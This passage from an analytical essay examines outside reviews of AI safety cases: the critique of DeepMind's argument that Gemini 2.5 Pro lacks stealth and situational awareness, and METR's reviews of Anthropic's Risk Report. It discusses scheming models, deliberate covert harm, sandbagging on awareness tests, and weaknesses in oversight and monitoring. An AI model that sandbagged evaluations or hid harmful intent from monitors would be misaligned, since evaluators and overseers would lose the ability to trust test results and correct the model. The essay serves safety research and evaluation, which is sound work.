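DeepMind could rescue the premise by defining severe harm more strictly. Another of its papers from 2025 describes severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and the CrowdStrike failure arguably wasn't one. But the term has to mean the same thing throughout the argument, so the conclusion would then no longer rule out a disaster on the scale of CrowdStrike's.

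One could also reply that CrowdStrike's oversight was unusually poor. But if "default oversight" means oversight good enough to prevent severe harm, the premise is true by definition. DeepMind would then have to show that its own oversight is that good.

The best reply is that both events were accidents, whereas DeepMind's text is about deliberate and covert harm. Companies release so many software updates that a few will cause disasters by chance, but this doesn't show that an employee could cause one deliberately without being very good at hiding. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, where a trader's concealed, unauthorised positions cost the bank about €4.9 billion in 2008. That concealment was deliberate, but the trader wasn't trying to harm the bank.

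The reply works for DeepMind's text but not for the broader claim in its diagram. After talking to DeepMind, the reviewers understood that the broad wording was intentional, because the company assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. In that case accidents are relevant, and CrowdStrike is a good counterexample. It doesn't refute the narrower premise about deliberate harm, but that premise still needs evidence, however accidents are classified.

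DeepMind had an opportunity to comment on a draft of the review, but the review's main text does not report a reply. In its original paper, DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters in the reviewers' detailed list, while maintaining that its argument would hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind neither estimated the resulting risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

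The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research, and they applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They call the case unusually explicit about its structure and say its gaps reflect the state of the field.

### What the test results support

The reviewers judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show stealth or awareness on DeepMind's tasks, but weak support to the claim that it lacked these abilities in deployment. A model might fail the awareness tests because it is bad at using tools, or it might gain awareness later from its instructions and memory.

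Barrett and colleagues also found that nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one pattern, so they counted about three distinct tests. To use invented numbers, suppose that a model without awareness fails each test 95% of the time, that a model with awareness fails it 50% of the time, and that we start out thinking the two equally likely. Eleven independent failures would make us 99.9% confident that the model lacks awareness, but three would make us only 87% confident.

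The reviewers used verbal grades, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", instead of publishing numbers of this kind, because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the tests too closely related. The two members who weighed the evidence found the exercise a valuable discipline but did not find its results directly useful.

A further objection is that the evidence is partly circular. Poor test results show a lack of ability only if the model performed as well as it could. Deliberately doing badly on a test, known as sandbagging, requires the model to have some awareness that it is being tested. So one reason to trust poor results on awareness tests is that the model lacks awareness, which is what the tests were meant to show.

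This circle is in the reasons for believing a premise, whereas in Anselm's argument a premise was equivalent to the conclusion. The premises and conclusion here are distinct statements, and Rushby's criteria for begging the question would not detect the circle. Independent evidence that the model was trying would break it, and the reviewers mention methods that examine a model's internal workings or try to draw out hidden abilities.

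### What a proof checker could have found

Most of the review's findings required knowledge of AI, accidents or safety engineering. The table shows what a formal version of DeepMind's argument could have contributed to some of them.

| Finding | Contribution of a formal check |
|---|---|
| The diagram claims more than the text supports | The proof fails if "severe harm" and "severe harm through scheming" are separate terms |
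| Nothing explains why the test results support the claims about ability | The proof fails until someone adds a premise |
| "Severe harm" has no definition | None, because a checker accepts undefined terms |
| The premise about human oversight lacks evidence | The premise appears in the list of axioms, with nothing to mark it as weak |
| CrowdStrike contradicts the oversight premise | The checker can confirm the contradiction once someone has entered the facts |
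| Nine of the eleven awareness tests overlap | None |
| Trust in the awareness tests partly assumes their result | None |

The contributions in the first two rows are valuable, but they depend on how someone translates the argument. A translator who used one symbol for both kinds of harm would hide the gap between the diagram and the text, and the proof would succeed. A charitable translator could easily make this misformalisation, because DeepMind's text doesn't consistently separate the two kinds of harm either.

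The review provides little evidence on Graydon's question of whether formality helps. The reviewers noticed many of the problems when they read the case individually, before the structured analysis began. They had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, which may have helped them, but they found that the members with the most experience of AI, testing and safety engineering noticed the most at that stage. No other team reviewed the same case without the method, so nobody can tell how much it added.

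### Accepting a conclusion but not the argument for it

A reviewer can think that a safety case reaches the right conclusion for inadequate reasons. This happened with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, where the company uses eight main claims to argue that its models' misalignment poses a low risk of catastrophe. They include the following:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.
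- Severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment exists, something is somewhat likely to stop it from causing a catastrophe.

These claims can work as separate barriers, because a catastrophe of this kind would require all three to fail. Suppose the chance of unnoticed misalignment is 5%, the chance that the model has the necessary abilities is 20%, and the chance that the safeguards fail is 40%. If these are independent, the risk is 0.4%. Three uncertain claims can therefore justify a confident conclusion, unlike the 20 premises, which all had to be true. But if the barriers tend to fail together, the risk could be as high as 5%.

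Anthropic also includes the claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning roughly that it has considered the important ways a catastrophe could happen. Safety arguments often leave this assumption unstated. Writing it down lets reviewers challenge it, but no proof checker can confirm it, just as none could confirm that the seL4 developers had listed every relevant condition.

METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They relied much less on the safeguards or on training meant to give models the right goals. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

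METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If Anthropic would have concluded that the risk was low either way, its conclusion is little evidence that the risk was low. METR's reason for agreeing also holds only for a limited time, because models keep becoming more capable. A regulator who recorded only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss both points.

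Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case had no comparable material.

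METR reached similar verdicts on a different risk, that AI models could dangerously speed up AI research. In May METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

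Feakins and colleagues extend the criticism from single reports to a line of research, finding significant limitations in the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have based on ideas from safety engineering. They use a case study on deceptive AI and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities to show what the established methods could add. Their standards, like many of those in the DeepMind review, come from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, so the two critiques aren't fully independent.

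Those industries can usually spend longer on a safety case than AI developers do. DeepMind's argument covered only Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors over the next four months. The outside review took three months of work and appeared eleven months after the safety case, well after that period had ended. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether reviews can be made much faster. DeepMind's argument depends on the model being bad at planning and situational awareness, but developers are constantly trying to improve both because they make a model more useful. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that a safety case state which observations would make it invalid.
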